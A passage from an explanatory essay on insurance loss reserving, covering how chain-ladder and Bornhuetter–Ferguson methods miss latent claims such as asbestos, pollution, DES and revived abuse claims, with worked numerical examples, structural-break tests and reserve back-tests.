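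Chance errors tend to cancel out across insurers, but a shared error doesn't. Suppose claims will really cost 90% of premium, every insurer expects 70%, and only 30% of losses are reported in the first year. Reported claims will average 27% of premium. Chain-ladder divides reported claims by 0.3, so the insurers' estimates scatter widely around 90%, and their average is about right. Bornhuetter–Ferguson adds the expected unreported losses (70% of the expected 70%, or 49% of premium) to the reported 27%, so the average estimate is 76%. Including more insurers with the same prior would not bring that average closer to 90%.

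Cifci and colleagues conclude that reliance on slow-reacting methods was a root cause of the shortfall. Their best evidence is that the posted estimates were much closer to their Bornhuetter–Ferguson figures than to their chain-ladder figures, both for individual insurers and for the industry. But they inferred the method from the numbers and didn't observe what each insurer's actuaries did. An insurer that held its loss ratio steady to smooth its profits, or to avoid admitting that it had charged too little, would have posted similar figures. The results for individual insurers also leave out companies that were no longer in the data nine years later, and some of those may have failed because their reserves were too low.

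Even if the argument is right, it doesn't follow that each insurer should have used chain-ladder. In the other liability line, that would have raised a typical insurer's error from about 50 to 71 points of premium and made its reported profits swing with the timing of a few claims. Cifci, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of income smoothing on accounting aggregates*, a refereed paper on the same question, call the smoothing "individually rational" but say it distorts the industry benchmarks that insurers use for pricing and reserving. Those benchmarks can feed into later priors, so one year's shared error may carry over into the next.

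*Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds* (2016) found a similar effect in forecasts of company earnings. It tracked what users of the website Estimize looked at before forecasting. Those who viewed more public information relied less on their own information, and their individual forecasts improved, but the average of all the forecasts got worse.

The 2022 draft suggests that regulators run chain-ladder on the combined triangles of the whole industry, where chance matters less, and use the result as a warning about reserves. For workers' compensation and commercial auto, this would have picked up much of the deterioration of the late 1990s from the first year's claims, because the extra losses were already showing up in the industry's payments.

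## Latent claims: losses nobody anticipated when the policy was written

The shortfall of the late 1990s came from familiar kinds of claims, and regulators could have spotted much of it early. Latent claims, a class of claims that emerges long after the policy began and that the insurer didn't anticipate when it wrote the policy, give less warning. The Latent Claims Working Party (1990), a group of British actuaries, tried to define them more exactly in a report to a convention in Newquay. The Casualty Actuarial Society reprinted the report for its American members, warning that the convention papers were unrefereed and that this one was the profession's first attempt to understand the subject.

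### The 1990 definition

Under the working party's definition, latent claims are an identifiable category, the insurer did not anticipate them when it wrote the business, and their cost-weighted mean delay is more than five years. The delay runs from the start of the policy to the day the insurer hears of the claim. Suppose an insurer hears about two claims of £1,000 after two years and one claim of £8,000 after ten. The simple average delay is 4.7 years, but the cost-weighted mean is

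(1,000 × 2 + 1,000 × 2 + 8,000 × 10) ÷ 10,000 = 8.4 years

If several policies share the cost of a claim, each policy's delay counts. For a worker who breathed dust from 1960 to 1979 and claimed at the start of 1980, twenty annual policies might pay equal shares. The delays from the start of each policy to the claim would run from 1 to 20 years, with a mean of 10.5.

The well-known examples were also all new types of claim that came from gradual processes, and large numbers were already pending when the first reports came in. The working party decided that the long delay and the failure to anticipate the claims are what matter to an insurer, and it called the gradual process "coincidental". A one-day chemical spill could cause the same trouble if its effects stayed hidden for ten years. The working party had set out to study latent disease but widened the subject to include pollution and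 the cost of asbestos in buildings, since these caused insurers much the same problems.

When an injury develops gradually, the amount the insurer owes can depend on whether it counts as one claim or several. Suppose a worker's injury develops over ten policy years and is worth £5,000, and the employer bears the first £500 of each claim. The insurer pays £4,500 if the injury counts as one claim, but nothing if each year counts as a separate £500 claim. For very large claims, counting each year separately can instead increase what the insurer pays, because it may owe up to the policy limit for every year rather than once. Older policies, written with sudden accidents in mind, often didn't make clear which rule applied.

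Whether a claim is latent also depends on when the insurer sold the policy, so the same disease can be latent on a 1960 policy and long-tail on a 1990 policy. The working party planned to stop calling deafness claims latent once insurers had cleared the backlog of old ones. New deafness claims would still arrive late, but they would count as long-tail because insurers would expect them and could charge for them.

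The definition is easier to apply in hindsight than when setting a reserve. Nobody can measure the mean delay until claims have arrived, and an actuary can't list the latent claims on this year's policies, because listing a claim means anticipating it. The five-year threshold may not fit all of the working party's examples. One possible exception is tenosynovitis, an inflammation of the tendons caused by repetitive movements. In the group's survey of insurers, these claims fell mainly on policies from the 1980s, and most of the affected insurers first heard of them between 1985 and 1989. The average delay may therefore have been under five years, although only a handful of insurers reported tenosynovitis claims.

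### Harm, cause, liability and cover

In the earlier example of factory workers who breathe a harmful dust, the factory's insurer pays nothing until someone notices that the workers are ill, connects the illness with the dust, establishes that the factory is legally liable, and shows that its policy covers the loss. The physical harm, its link to a product or activity, the legal liability, or the insurer's duty to pay may therefore be unrecognized when the insurer writes the policy. Sorting the working party's cases by which of these was unrecognized helps to explain why the cases developed so differently, although the working party didn't sort them this way.

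Much of the harm from DES (diethylstilboestrol), a synthetic hormone, fell on people who hadn't been born when doctors prescribed it. US regulators approved the drug in 1941 and extended the approval to preventing miscarriages in 1947. More than 4 million women took it during pregnancy. After a link with abnormalities in their daughters emerged in 1971, regulators banned its use in pregnant women. By 1990 three generations were claiming. Women who had taken the drug alleged cancers, their children alleged cancers and abnormal reproductive organs, and their grandchildren alleged conditions such as cerebral palsy, which they blamed on their mothers' abnormalities. The courts hadn't yet settled whether the harm to grandchildren was real. An insurer that covered a DES manufacturer in 1947 couldn't have found most of this harm by examining the patients. Even in 1990 it couldn't know how many generations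 would have valid claims.

Many users of the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that the US company A H Robins marketed from the late 1960s, did not link their injuries to it. It harmed some women almost immediately and others, the majority, only after a delay. The scale of the problem became apparent from about 1975, and large numbers of claims followed a few years later, after television programmes began warning users. The claims eventually came to four or five times the insurance that Robins had bought, and the company went into bankruptcy in 1985. The judge allowed no new claims after April 30, 1986, so filings fell sharply after their 1985 peak. The timing of claims therefore depended as much on publicity and the court deadline as on when the injuries occurred.

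Vibration white finger is harder to classify. It damages the nerves and blood vessels in the hands of people who use vibrating tools, such as drills and riveting equipment. UK insurers received about 150 claims for it in 1984 and 10,000 in 1988. The number of sick workers is unlikely to have grown 67-fold in four years. The working party mentions no medical discovery or change in the law, but says trade unions were heavily involved in presenting claims. Perhaps many workers learned from their unions that their tools had caused the damage, or that they could claim for it. Most claims were for £500 to £1,500, so 10,000 would have cost very roughly £5 million to £15 million.

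British workers with damaged hearing also faced a legal obstacle until 1963, when a change in limitation law, which sets how long people have to sue, made it possible for them to claim damages from their employers. The government published a booklet called *Noise and the Worker* in the same year, so it is hard to separate the effect of the law from that of publicity. The first successful claim did not come until 1971, and large numbers of claims began only in the late 1970s. Young workers can often compensate for hearing loss and may not notice it until ageing makes it worse. The unions could also handle only so many claims at a time, while about a million manufacturing employees had hearing loss caused by noise.

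Liability can stay unrecognized long after the harm is known. F. Hoffman, who worked for the insurer Prudential of America, concluded in 1918 that life insurers should turn away asbestos workers. Injury claims against asbestos producers didn't arrive in large numbers until around 1980.

In 1980, the US Congress created new liability for past pollution through a law known as CERCLA, which made anyone who had created, transported or deposited the toxic material at an abandoned waste site potentially liable for it. Some of the dumping was decades old. Hooker Chemical put 21,800 tons of toxic chemicals into an unfinished canal in New York State between 1947 and 1952. It then sold the site to a school board for $1, with a disclaimer of responsibility for injuries. An insurer pricing a chemical company's policy in 1950 could have known about the dumping and still not have expected a law like CERCLA.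 According to the working party, the main legal threats to polluters at that time were suits for nuisance and trespass.

Even after the law made polluters liable, their insurers disputed whether the policies covered the cost. Insurers generally maintained that they had never meant their liability policies to pay for cleaning up gradual pollution. Some US courts made them pay anyway, which the working party believed went against the intent of both insurer and policyholder. To show how much depends on such rulings, the group invented a New Jersey manufacturer facing a clean-up bill of $15 million. Its insurers could end up paying nothing or the full $15 million for the same pollution. They think there is a 1 in 4 chance that the court will rule that the policies cover the bill. After allowing for further disputes over exclusions and over which years' policies apply, their expected payment is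 $2.875 million.

A policyholder's own knowledge can also defeat its claim. Shell polluted the Rocky Mountain Arsenal, a site with an estimated clean-up cost of $3 billion to $4 billion, and a jury found that Shell's insurers didn't have to pay. The evidence included a 1965 internal memorandum warning that Shell's disposal method could injure people and animals. An appeal was pending in 1990.

Similar disputes continue. In 2014 the National Football League agreed to settle the head-injury claims of roughly 5,000 former players for an estimated $1 billion. Two insurers had already gone to court over what the league's policies covered. Hunton's *Tackling Insurance Wording* (2026), a law firm's account of the case, describes a New York appeal ruling of October 1, 2026. One insurer had argued that the injuries weren't accidents because hits are part of football. The court held that the relevant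 event was the development of brain disease, not the hits. It also held that the insurer, not the league, had the burden of proof on whether the injuries fell within its policy periods.

### Abuse claims revived by statute

In October 2025 California's governor signed AB 250, which lets people sue over sexual assaults after the legal deadline has passed. According to Mondaq's *California Again Resurrects Stale Sexual Assault Claims* (2025), the law allows these suits from January 1, 2026 to December 31, 2027, against private employers but not public bodies. The plaintiff must allege that the defendant covered up, or tried to cover up, an earlier assault. Confidentiality agreements can count as a cover-up even if they were legal when signed.

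Legal liability was the missing element here. Sexual assault was always unlawful, and many victims presumably knew what had happened and who was responsible, but they could no longer sue once the deadline had passed. Under a similar law on childhood abuse, Los Angeles County agreed to pay $4 billion, and later another $828 million, to people who said they had been abused, in some cases decades earlier, in places such as county-run facilities. Recruiters allegedly signed up some people with fraudulent claims. If they did, an insurer couldn't predict the number of claims even from an accurate count of the victims.

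CNA, a large US insurer, is among those still paying for old policies. CNA Financial (2026) reported an after-tax charge of $77 million for "legacy mass tort" claims in the second quarter of 2026, following $88 million a year earlier. It didn't say how much of this was for abuse, but it warns in its risk disclosures, reproduced in Quiver Quantitative's *Risk Factors Dashboard*, that laws reviving abuse claims make the number of future claims more uncertain. In *Claim and Claim Adjustment Expense Reserves*, a note to its 2025 accounts, CNA says it bases its reserves mainly on the facts of each case, experience with similar cases and past development patterns. None of these is a way to predict when a legislature will reopen an expired deadline. In its *Segment information*, another insurer, Chubb, groups molestation claims with asbestos and environmental claims as part of the old business it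 is running off.

Revived claims on policies from several decades ago fit the 1990 definition well, but those on a policy sold to a Californian employer today would not. An earlier revival window closed at the end of 2023, and the legislature has amended the statute at least four times in less than seven years, so an insurer now has good reason to expect further revivals. It can raise its price or try to exclude such claims.

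### Inflation, catastrophes and slow reporting

Claims inflation can damage a reserve as badly as a latent class of claims, but it raises the cost of claims the insurer already expects. Swiss Re notes that injury claims usually inflate much faster than general prices because legislation and social attitudes change. CNA warns about both problems in its disclosures. It links the number of abuse claims to revival laws and the size of those claims to "social inflation", the rise in awards as attitudes change.

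Suppose an insurer expects 100 claims of $100,000 each. It would need another $2 million if awards rose by 20%, or if a new law revived 20 old claims of the same size. The insurer would see the higher awards as it settled its ordinary claims, but the revived claims wouldn't appear in its records until the law passed.

A latent loss may already be building up on policies that expired years ago. A rare catastrophe of a known kind, such as an earthquake, may cost more than any latent disease, but insurers know that earthquakes happen and can charge for them or limit their cover. The date and cause of an earthquake are usually obvious. An earthquake that happens next year isn't part of this year's IBNR, because the loss hasn't occurred yet.

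Claims can arrive late even when their cause is known, because reporting is slow. The first major wave of asbestos injury claims reached the London market around 1982, about two years after it reached the United States. London insurers mostly provided reinsurance and the upper layers of cover, so claims had to pass through other insurers first, and lawyers were still arguing about which policies should pay. The claims were latent on the old policies, but the last two years of delay were a reporting lag, since anyone following the American cases could by then expect the claims.

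### The 1990 survey and the guess about AIDS

The working party sent a questionnaire to 276 UK insurers. By mid-August 1990 it had 67 replies, and 50 of those insurers had significant exposure to latent claims. Most of the others had only started underwriting in the 1980s. Insurers with latent claims had more reason to reply, so the proportion exposed in the whole market was probably lower than three in four. The table gives the share of respondents exposed to each type of latent claim and, among those exposed, the share that held a specific IBNR reserve for it.

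| Type of claim | Exposed | Of those, holding a specific IBNR reserve |
|---|---|---|
| Asbestos injury | 64% | 56% |
| Pollution | 61% | 63% |
| Asbestos in buildings | 48% | 53% |
| Deafness | 45% | 20% |
| DES | 40% | 37% |
| Dalkon Shield | 22% | 7% |
| Vibration white finger | 15% | 20% |

Only 12% of the exposed insurers held an IBNR reserve for all latent claims combined. None of the respondents calculated these reserves as a percentage of premium, the usual starting point for Bornhuetter–Ferguson. They generally analysed past claim amounts and reporting patterns, or estimated their exposure. Most had received their first latent claims since 1975, though the policies involved went back to before 1950.

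The working party also considered what the next latent claims might be. Its only serious candidate was AIDS, but it then argued against the idea. Doctors closely monitored haemophiliacs and others who had caught the virus from blood products, so the delay before discovery would normally be short. Rich countries screened their blood supplies, and there was little risk of infection in an ordinary workplace. The remaining possibility it raised was a class action against drug companies for failing to find a cure. The working party accepted that there would always be latent claims nobody had foreseen, but its own guess started from a disease that people in the industry were already discussing. Sexual abuse isn't among the report's examples or the additional types it lists from the survey replies, such as lead exposure and dermatitis.

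## Why a new cause of loss defeats both methods

The working party was looking for the next kind of latent claim in 1990, but an actuary can calculate a reserve by chain-ladder or Bornhuetter–Ferguson without doing so. Suppose insurers A and B charged the same premiums and both have the four-year triangle from the earlier examples, with amounts in millions. B's customers include factories whose workers breathed a harmful dust in years 1 to 4, but nobody has connected the dust with any illness yet. Both insurers will calculate the same reserve, which will be too low for B.

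### Same inputs, same reserve

The argument has four steps:

1. Chain-ladder calculates IBNR from the triangle. Bornhuetter–Ferguson also uses the premiums and an expected loss ratio, which normally comes from past claims.
2. Until someone recognizes the cause, an insurer that covers it can have the same triangle, premiums and expected loss ratio as an insurer that doesn't.
3. The same inputs to the same formula give the same answer.
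4. So neither method can give B a higher reserve than A, although B owes more.

The argument assumes that chain-ladder uses only past claims, and this follows from the formulas. In *On the impact of outliers in loss reserving* (2022), for example, the development factors and ultimate losses are calculated from past claims alone. A tail factor may come from another insurer's data, but those are past claims too. The Bornhuetter–Ferguson formula accepts any expected loss, so its reliance on past claims alone is a matter of practice.

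The two triangles won't always match exactly. A few of B's workers might already have claimed for what looked like ordinary bronchitis. B's totals would then be slightly higher than A's, but an actuary couldn't distinguish the difference from normal variation. The factors would project only a few more claims.

Suppose B's dust claims will come to 160 million. A needs IBNR of 204.8 million and B needs 364.8 million. Chain-ladder gives both insurers 204.8 million, and Bornhuetter–Ferguson, with an expected loss ratio of 70% for every accident year, gives both 202.2 million. Any other formula with these inputs would also give both insurers the same reserve, so it could not be right for both. The midpoint, 284.8 million, would be 80 million too high for A and 80 million too low for B. Mack's standard error is also calculated from the triangle, and here it is zero for both insurers.

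Combining the whole industry's triangles wouldn't help either, because if no insurer has received a dust claim, the combined triangle doesn't contain one.

*What Paid Triangles Identify about Reserve Uncertainty* (Van Oirbeek, 2026) examines the related question of how much of a reserve's uncertainty an actuary can learn from a triangle of payments and how much has to come from assumptions. In the paper's model, every accident year has a hidden multiplier that makes all its claims more or less frequent. The spread of these multipliers can account for most of the reserve's uncertainty, because each multiplier affects all of a year's future payments together. The standard approach fits a separate level to each accident year, and these levels absorb the multipliers, so the best estimate of the spread is always zero. If the actuary anchors the levels in advance, a triangle with ten accident years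 supplies only ten totals from which to estimate the spread. In the paper's simulations, the 90th percentile of such estimates was at least 4.7 times the 10th percentile.

A hidden cause is harder to handle than the multipliers. The multipliers affect the payments in the triangle, so an actuary with enough triangles from the same process could work out their spread. B's dust hasn't affected any payment, so more triangles like B's would add no information about it. A separate triangle for dust claims would have no payments in any accident year, and Van Oirbeek notes that such years need an anchor "from a prior or from an exposure".

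### Year 5, when the claims arrive

In year 5 a medical study links the dust with lung disease, and B's factory workers claim on the policies of years 1 to 4. Each of these accident years gains 40 million in reported claims. The factories stopped using the dust at the end of year 4, so accident year 5 is free of it and has 140 million of ordinary claims. The ordinary claims on the older years arrive exactly as projected. B's triangle now looks like this:

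| Accident year | Age 1 | Age 2 | Age 3 | Age 4 | Age 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 100 | 150 | 180 | 198 | 238 |
| Year 2 | 110 | 165 | 198 | 257.8 | |
| Year 3 | 120 | 180 | 256 | | |
| Year 4 | 130 | 235 | | | |
| Year 5 | 140 | | | | |

Without the dust, the latest diagonal would have been 198, 217.8, 216, 195 and 140.

B held an IBNR reserve of 204.8 million for years 1 to 4. Ordinary claims used up 120.8 million of it during year 5, and the remaining 84.0 million is needed for ordinary claims on those years that are still to come. The reserve therefore contained nothing for the 160 million of dust claims. The shortfall was 78% of B's IBNR reserve, even though the method predicted every ordinary claim perfectly.

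B's actuary then recalculates the development factors. The factor from age 1 to age 2 becomes

(150 + 165 + 180 + 235) ÷ (100 + 110 + 120 + 130) = 1.587

The next three development factors become 1.281, 1.206 and 1.202. Without the dust they would have been 1.2, 1.1 and 1. The table shows the new IBNR, assuming a premium of 390 million for year 5 and an expected loss ratio still at 70%. It lists Bornhuetter–Ferguson twice, once with the old factors and once with the new ones.

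| Accident year | Chain-ladder, no dust claims | Chain-ladder, with dust claims | Bornhuetter–Ferguson, old factors | Bornhuetter–Ferguson, new factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Year 2 | 0.0 | 52.1 | 0.0 | 36.5 |
| Year 3 | 21.6 | 115.1 | 21.6 | 73.8 |
| Year 4 | 62.4 | 201.3 | 61.1 | 116.3 |
| Year 5 | 137.2 | 272.5 | 135.1 | 180.3 |
| Total (before rounding) | 221.2 | 640.8 | 217.8 | 406.9 |

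The dust claims nearly triple the chain-ladder reserve, from 221.2 to 640.8 million. They fall in four accident years at four different ages, so they raise all four development factors, and the increases compound for younger years because the chain ladder multiplies them by the factor for every later age. Accident year 5, which has no dust claims, gets almost twice the IBNR it needs. The chain ladder adds nothing for year 1, even though that year has just received 40 million of claims at an age when the actuary thought it was complete.

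With its old inputs, Bornhuetter–Ferguson adds nothing to IBNR. Its estimate of the ultimate loss rises by the 160 million already reported but includes no further dust claims. With the new factors, its IBNR rises to 406.9 million because the formula treats more of each year's expected ordinary losses as unreported. This is also wrong, because ordinary claims are still arriving on their old schedule.

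The error can spread into later priors. If the actuary divides the new chain-ladder ultimates by the premiums, the loss ratio appears to climb from 85% for year 1 to 121% for year 4. The true ratios are between 82% and 85%, with no upward trend, if no more dust claims arrive.

An experienced actuary would probably reject the 640.8 million, because year 4 has grown by a factor of 1.81, whereas every earlier year grew by 1.5. The obvious remedy is to take the dust claims out of the triangle and estimate them separately. The estimate for ordinary claims is then still 221.2 million, but the actuary has only one year of dust claims to use in judging how many more will come.

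### Whether the wave is over or beginning

One year of claims fits very different futures. The table gives three of them, with the IBNR that B would need in each.

| Future dust claims | IBNR needed |
|---|---|
| None | 221.2 |
| 160 million a year for three years | 701.2 |
| 320, 480 and 640 million over the next three years | 1,661.2 |

The triangle at the end of year 5 is the same in all three cases, so chain-ladder gives 640.8 million each time. This happens to be fairly close to 701.2 million, but it is allocated to the wrong accident years. If every older accident year receives another 40 million a year for three years, year 1 will need 120 million and has no IBNR, while year 5 has 135 million too much.

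B's actuary also can't tell from the triangle that year 5 is free of the dust. Accident year 4 looked normal at the end of its first year too, and its dust claims arrived a year later. The actuary knows year 5 is free of the dust only because someone at the factories said when they stopped using it.

Early claims from latent causes have sometimes been the peak and sometimes not. An insurer that treated the early vibration white finger claims as the peak would have badly underestimated later claims, whereas Dalkon Shield filings fell sharply after the court's deadline.

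Kuang, Nielsen and Nielsen (2010), in *Forecasting in an extended chain-ladder-type model*, analyse the same difficulty with a simple example. Suppose a calendar-year effect has been zero in every year of the triangle except the last, when it jumps to z. They compare three forecasts of the next year's effect. The first extends the straight line that best fits all the years, the second adds the average past change to the latest level, and the third repeats the latest jump. The errors below are for a triangle with eleven calendar years, the size they use for their real data. A plus sign means the forecast is too high.

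| Forecast | Effect returns to 0 | Effect stays at z | Effect rises to 2z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the line through all years | +0.36z | −0.64z | −1.64z |
| Start from the latest level | +1.10z | +0.10z | −0.90z |
| Repeat the latest jump | +2.00z | +1.00z | 0 |

The data are identical in all three futures, but each forecast works best in a different one. In the example, the jump has at least already happened, which prompts the actuary to look for an explanation. Kuang and colleagues call a jump after the last observed year the most difficult situation, because the investigator gets "no warning from the data". B was in that position at the end of year 4.

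### A steady flow of small causes

New causes of loss have appeared before, so past development factors may already reflect some claims from them. If so, an actuary could be reserving for unrecognized causes without knowing what they are, and the reserve of 204.8 million might include more for them than the example suggests.

There is a mathematical reason to take this seriously. The model that Kuang and colleagues use describes the logarithm of the claims that arrive on accident year i at age j by

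μ(i,j) = α(i) + β(j) + γ(i+j−1) + δ

where α is the effect of the accident year, β the effect of age, γ the effect of the calendar year and δ the overall level. Without γ, this is a version of chain-ladder. Suppose that γ rises by the same amount d every calendar year, so that γ(t) = c + d×t. Then

μ(i,j) = [α(i) + d×i] + [β(j) + d×(j−1)] + [δ + c]

and no separate calendar-year term remains. An ordinary chain-ladder model therefore absorbs any influence that grows at a constant percentage rate. Steady inflation is the usual example, but a steady trickle of new kinds of claim would have much the same effect.

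The objection is weaker for causes that are rare and large. Suppose new causes cost an insurer 4 million a year on average. If they cost 4 million every year, a triangle with ten calendar years contains ten years of such claims, and its factors allow for more. But if each year has a 1-in-40 chance of a new cause costing 160 million, the average is the same and 78% of ten-year triangles contain no new cause. An insurer with one of those triangles would allow nothing for new causes, while one that had just suffered such a loss would allow far too much.

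Long reporting delays are another obstacle. A ten-year triangle has no column for a disease claim that arrives twenty years after the accident year, so any allowance for it would have to be in the tail factor. Actuaries may also work with data that has had large latent losses removed, as with Mack's general liability triangle. The factors may well include an allowance for losses on the scale of vibration white finger, but they are unlikely to include one for losses on the scale of asbestos.

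### Models with a calendar-year effect

An actuary who suspects a change can keep the calendar-year effect, γ, in the model and estimate it. *Generalized Log-Normal Chain-Ladder* (Kuang and Nielsen, 2018) describes a standard statistical test (an F-test) of whether including γ improves the fit. For a triangle with k accident years, the chain-ladder model has 2k − 1 parameters and the extended model has 3k − 3. The paper uses twenty years of US casualty claims from the insurer XL Group, so the two models have 39 and 57 parameters, estimated from 210 figures.

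This could help B's actuary after year 5. The model could attribute the extra claims to the calendar year and leave the age pattern mostly unchanged, so it needn't repeat them at every later age as chain-ladder does. But the reserve depends on future calendar years. Each empty cell in the lower right of a triangle has data in its row and column, so the actuary has estimates of α and β for it, but there is no data on its diagonal. *Calendar Effect and Continuous Chain Ladder* therefore treats the diagonal effect, unlike the other two, as an extrapolation problem.

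Extrapolating is also difficult because the data can't determine how much of a steady trend belongs to the calendar-year effect. The trend can move between that effect and the other two without changing the fit. Kuang, Nielsen and Nielsen (2008), in *Forecasting with the age-period-cohort model and the extended chain-ladder model*, warn that forecasts may depend on an arbitrary choice of trend, and give a condition for avoiding this. A forecast that meets the condition can still be wrong about whether a jump will continue.

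In their 2010 paper, Kuang and colleagues recommend calculating all three forecasts and using judgement to choose between them. When the calendar-year effect was fairly stable, extending the line did slightly better than the other two. After a rapid change, only the other two performed well. The insurer RSA used the approach during the financial crisis of the late 2000s. Its actuaries already knew there was a crisis and could draw on outside information, such as which regions it had already reached.

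### Detecting a structural break

A structural break is a change in the process that produces or reports claims, after which past patterns no longer describe future ones. Detecting one early could limit the damage from a new cause of loss. *Modeling the number of hidden events subject to observation delay* (Crevecoeur, Antonio and Verbelen, 2019) simulates a simple break to compare how well different models perform. The simulated insurer's customers have an average of 100 accidents a day from the start of 1998. On January 1, 2003, the insurer launches an online reporting tool. Sunday reporting then rises from 1% of the weekday rate to 20%, and reporting on Saturdays and holidays also speeds up.

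The researchers generated 1,000 datasets and predicted the number of unreported claims with chain-ladder and with two models that use daily data on individual claims. The table shows the average errors.

| | December 31, 2003 | August 31, 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Chain-ladder | 12.5% too high | 7.0% too high |
| Daily model with the correct form | 0.1% too high | 0.0% |
| Daily model with an approximate form | 2.9% too low | 0.7% too low |

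Chain-ladder was too high because it still relied partly on the years of slower reporting. Without the break, it was only 2.7% and 1.2% too low on the same dates. The daily models did much better after the break, but they used separate reporting patterns estimated before and after January 1, 2003, which required knowing when the break happened. An insurer would know when it launched its own reporting tool, but it wouldn't know when a product began to harm people.

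The simulated break also changes only how quickly customers report accidents, and the accidents themselves stay the same. Crevecoeur and colleagues estimate the number of accidents on a given day as

accidents reported so far ÷ probability that an accident is reported by now

For a class of claims with no reports, the estimate is zero divided by a probability, which is zero. Working from individual claims makes the estimate more responsive to changes in reporting, but an unrecognized cause still gets no reserve.

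Peštová and Pešta (2015), in *Testing Structural Changes in Panel Data with Small Fixed Panel Size*, test for a break at an unknown date by looking for a year in which the average claims of many insurers shifted together. Their proof that the test will find a real break, given enough insurers, requires at least three observations after the change. With annual data, that means three years of changed claims.

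In simulations with ten years of data and a break halfway through, one version of the test detected the break 93% of the time when it affected all 200 insurers, but only 45% of the time when it affected a third of them. A new cause of loss that harms the customers of a few insurers would presumably be even harder to detect. In many scenarios, another version, which uses resampling, detected the break only about 5% of the time, roughly the rate expected by chance. The text of the corrected paper still includes the claim that this version performs better in every scenario, which the paper's table contradicts.

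Peštová and Pešta also applied the test to 157 US commercial auto insurers for 1988 to 1997 and found no break. The first accident year that the industry badly underestimated was 1997, so the data included only one affected year, which is too few for the proof to apply.

*LSTM-Based Detection of Structural Breaks in Property Insurance Loss Reserving* (Mbrice and Panigrahi, 2026) proposes a faster detector, a neural network that processes claims in order and learns which earlier information to keep or discard. Mbrice and Panigrahi plan to train it on Florida and Louisiana claims together with hurricane and sea temperature data, and hope to make reserves 15–20% more accurate for years with catastrophes. The paper contains a research design and some theorems, but no test results.

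Mbrice and Panigrahi claim in one theorem that the network will adjust to a break at least four periods sooner than a chain-ladder that averages five accident years. Their reasoning about chain-ladder is sound enough under the paper's assumptions, since with one year of new experience in a five-year average, at least 80% of the error in the development factor remains. Their reasoning about the network depends on assuming that its training data already cover conditions like those after the break. They accept that a network trained only on triangles from calm years would have no basis for recognizing what followed Hurricane Ian in 2022, but they expect the weather data to provide one.

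This assumption may hold for hurricanes, which people have measured for a long time, though it is less clear whether the training years, 2007 to 2011, contain enough of the right conditions. The assumption fails outright for an unrecognized cause, because nobody can choose training data that resemble the effects of something they haven't identified.

### What the actuary knows from elsewhere

Actuaries talk to claims staff, follow court cases and read about new diseases, and they can add an amount to a formula's result for anything they find. The same-triangle argument applies only to the methods themselves, because this judgement uses outside information that the methods lack.

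Some of what is called judgement adds no such input. Avanzi, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Ensemble distributional forecasting for insurance loss reserving*, note that actuaries may take a weighted average of several models and often choose the weights subjectively. At the end of year 4, chain-ladder gave B 204.8 million and Bornhuetter–Ferguson gave 202.2 million. Every weighted average of the two lies between those figures, but B needed 364.8 million. The actuary might even have been reassured that the two figures were so close, although they were close only because both methods used the same data.

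Avanzi and colleagues combine eighteen models and replace the subjective weights with ones based on how well each model predicts the most recent calendar years in the data. On simulated data with complicated patterns, this combination was more accurate than the best single model or an equally weighted combination. The improvement comes from better use of recorded claims, and a claim that hasn't arrived can't influence the weights.

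Outside information would have helped in several of the real cases. The 1918 warning to life insurers was decades old by 1950, so an insurer could have asked then how many asbestos workers its customers employed. B's actuary might have noticed a medical journal study of the dust or an unusual number of sick workers at one factory. Once someone suspects a cause, it is no longer wholly unrecognized, and the actuary can start asking who was exposed.

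Until someone suspects a new cause of loss, the actuary's judgement has the same limitation as the formula. If A and B look alike in every respect anyone thinks to check, judgement can't justify a larger reserve for B. The actuary could add a general margin to both reserves, which might be right on average across many insurers, but the triangle provides no basis for the size of that margin.

### Reserves and capital

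Insurers also hold capital, money beyond their estimated liabilities that can absorb unexpected losses. On this view, a reserve that leaves out unrecognized causes isn't defective, because capital exists to pay for those losses. Reserving for every imaginable loss would also bring back the problems of excessive reserves, such as unnecessarily high prices.

Some rules on reserves fit this division of labour. According to Avanzi and colleagues, Australia's regulator requires reserves that cover outstanding claims with a probability of at least 75%. Suppose B's ordinary claims will cost exactly 204.8 million and there is a 10% chance that a hidden cause adds another 160 million. A reserve of 204.8 million would be enough with a probability of 90%, so it would meet the 75% standard with nothing set aside for the hidden cause. A reserve equal to the average cost would have to be 16 million higher.

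Whether the omission is an error depends partly on what the reserve is for. An insurer can correctly describe 204.8 million as its best estimate for ordinary claims, but not as the expected cost of everything it owes, because the workers' injuries in years 1 to 4 were covered losses whether or not anyone knew about them. Under the New York law quoted earlier, the reserve had to include those losses.

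Moving the loss to capital also doesn't settle how much capital to hold. If B bases that amount on how much its past claims have varied, it uses the same triangle and gets the same answer as A, which would be zero with Mack's standard error. To hold enough for the dust claims, B would need a figure from outside its triangle, such as the industry-wide cost of past latent claims or a hypothetical scenario.

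## What back-tests and past reserve shortfalls show

An insurer can get a figure from outside its own triangle by looking at how wrong earlier reserves turned out to be. A back-test applies a method to old data and compares its estimate with what later happened. The main back-tests measure how well chain-ladder forecasts claims over about ten years. Much older accident years show how reserves can go wrong over several decades, but those errors also reflect insurers' own judgement, inflation, price cuts and court rulings.

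### A back-test on 452 portfolios

US insurers report their claims in Schedule P, a set of tables in the annual statement they file with state regulators. It shows the ten latest accident years separately and combines all earlier ones in a single "prior" row. Since insurers file it every year, a researcher can take an insurer's triangle from the end of 1997 and look up in later statements what the insurer later paid.

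Van Oirbeek ran this test on a Casualty Actuarial Society database of paid triangles for accident years 1988 to 1997. Each portfolio is one insurer's business in one of six lines. From 779 complete triangles, Van Oirbeek removed 148 with too many negative payments (money the insurer recovered) and 179 with a chain-ladder reserve of $100,000 or less. Neither exclusion depended on the outcomes. For the remaining 452, Van Oirbeek compared the chain-ladder reserve with payments over the next nine years.

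Chain-ladder reserves were usually too high. For every $100 reserved, later payments were $70 in the median portfolio and less than $100 in 78% of portfolios. They were less than $9 in a tenth of the portfolios and more than $126 in another tenth. For all the portfolios combined, excluding one where the calculation failed, payments were $85 per $100 reserved, which suggests that the larger portfolios had smaller percentage errors.

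Van Oirbeek also tested the ranges that actuaries put around such estimates. Actuaries often calculate these ranges with the bootstrap. They shuffle the differences between actual and fitted payments to make artificial triangles, recalculate the development factors for each, and simulate the future payments. After several hundred repetitions, the middle 95% of the simulated reserves should contain the real outcome about 95% of the time. The table shows how often it did under three assumptions about the variance of each payment. It also gives the width of each range as a percentage of what the insurer eventually paid.

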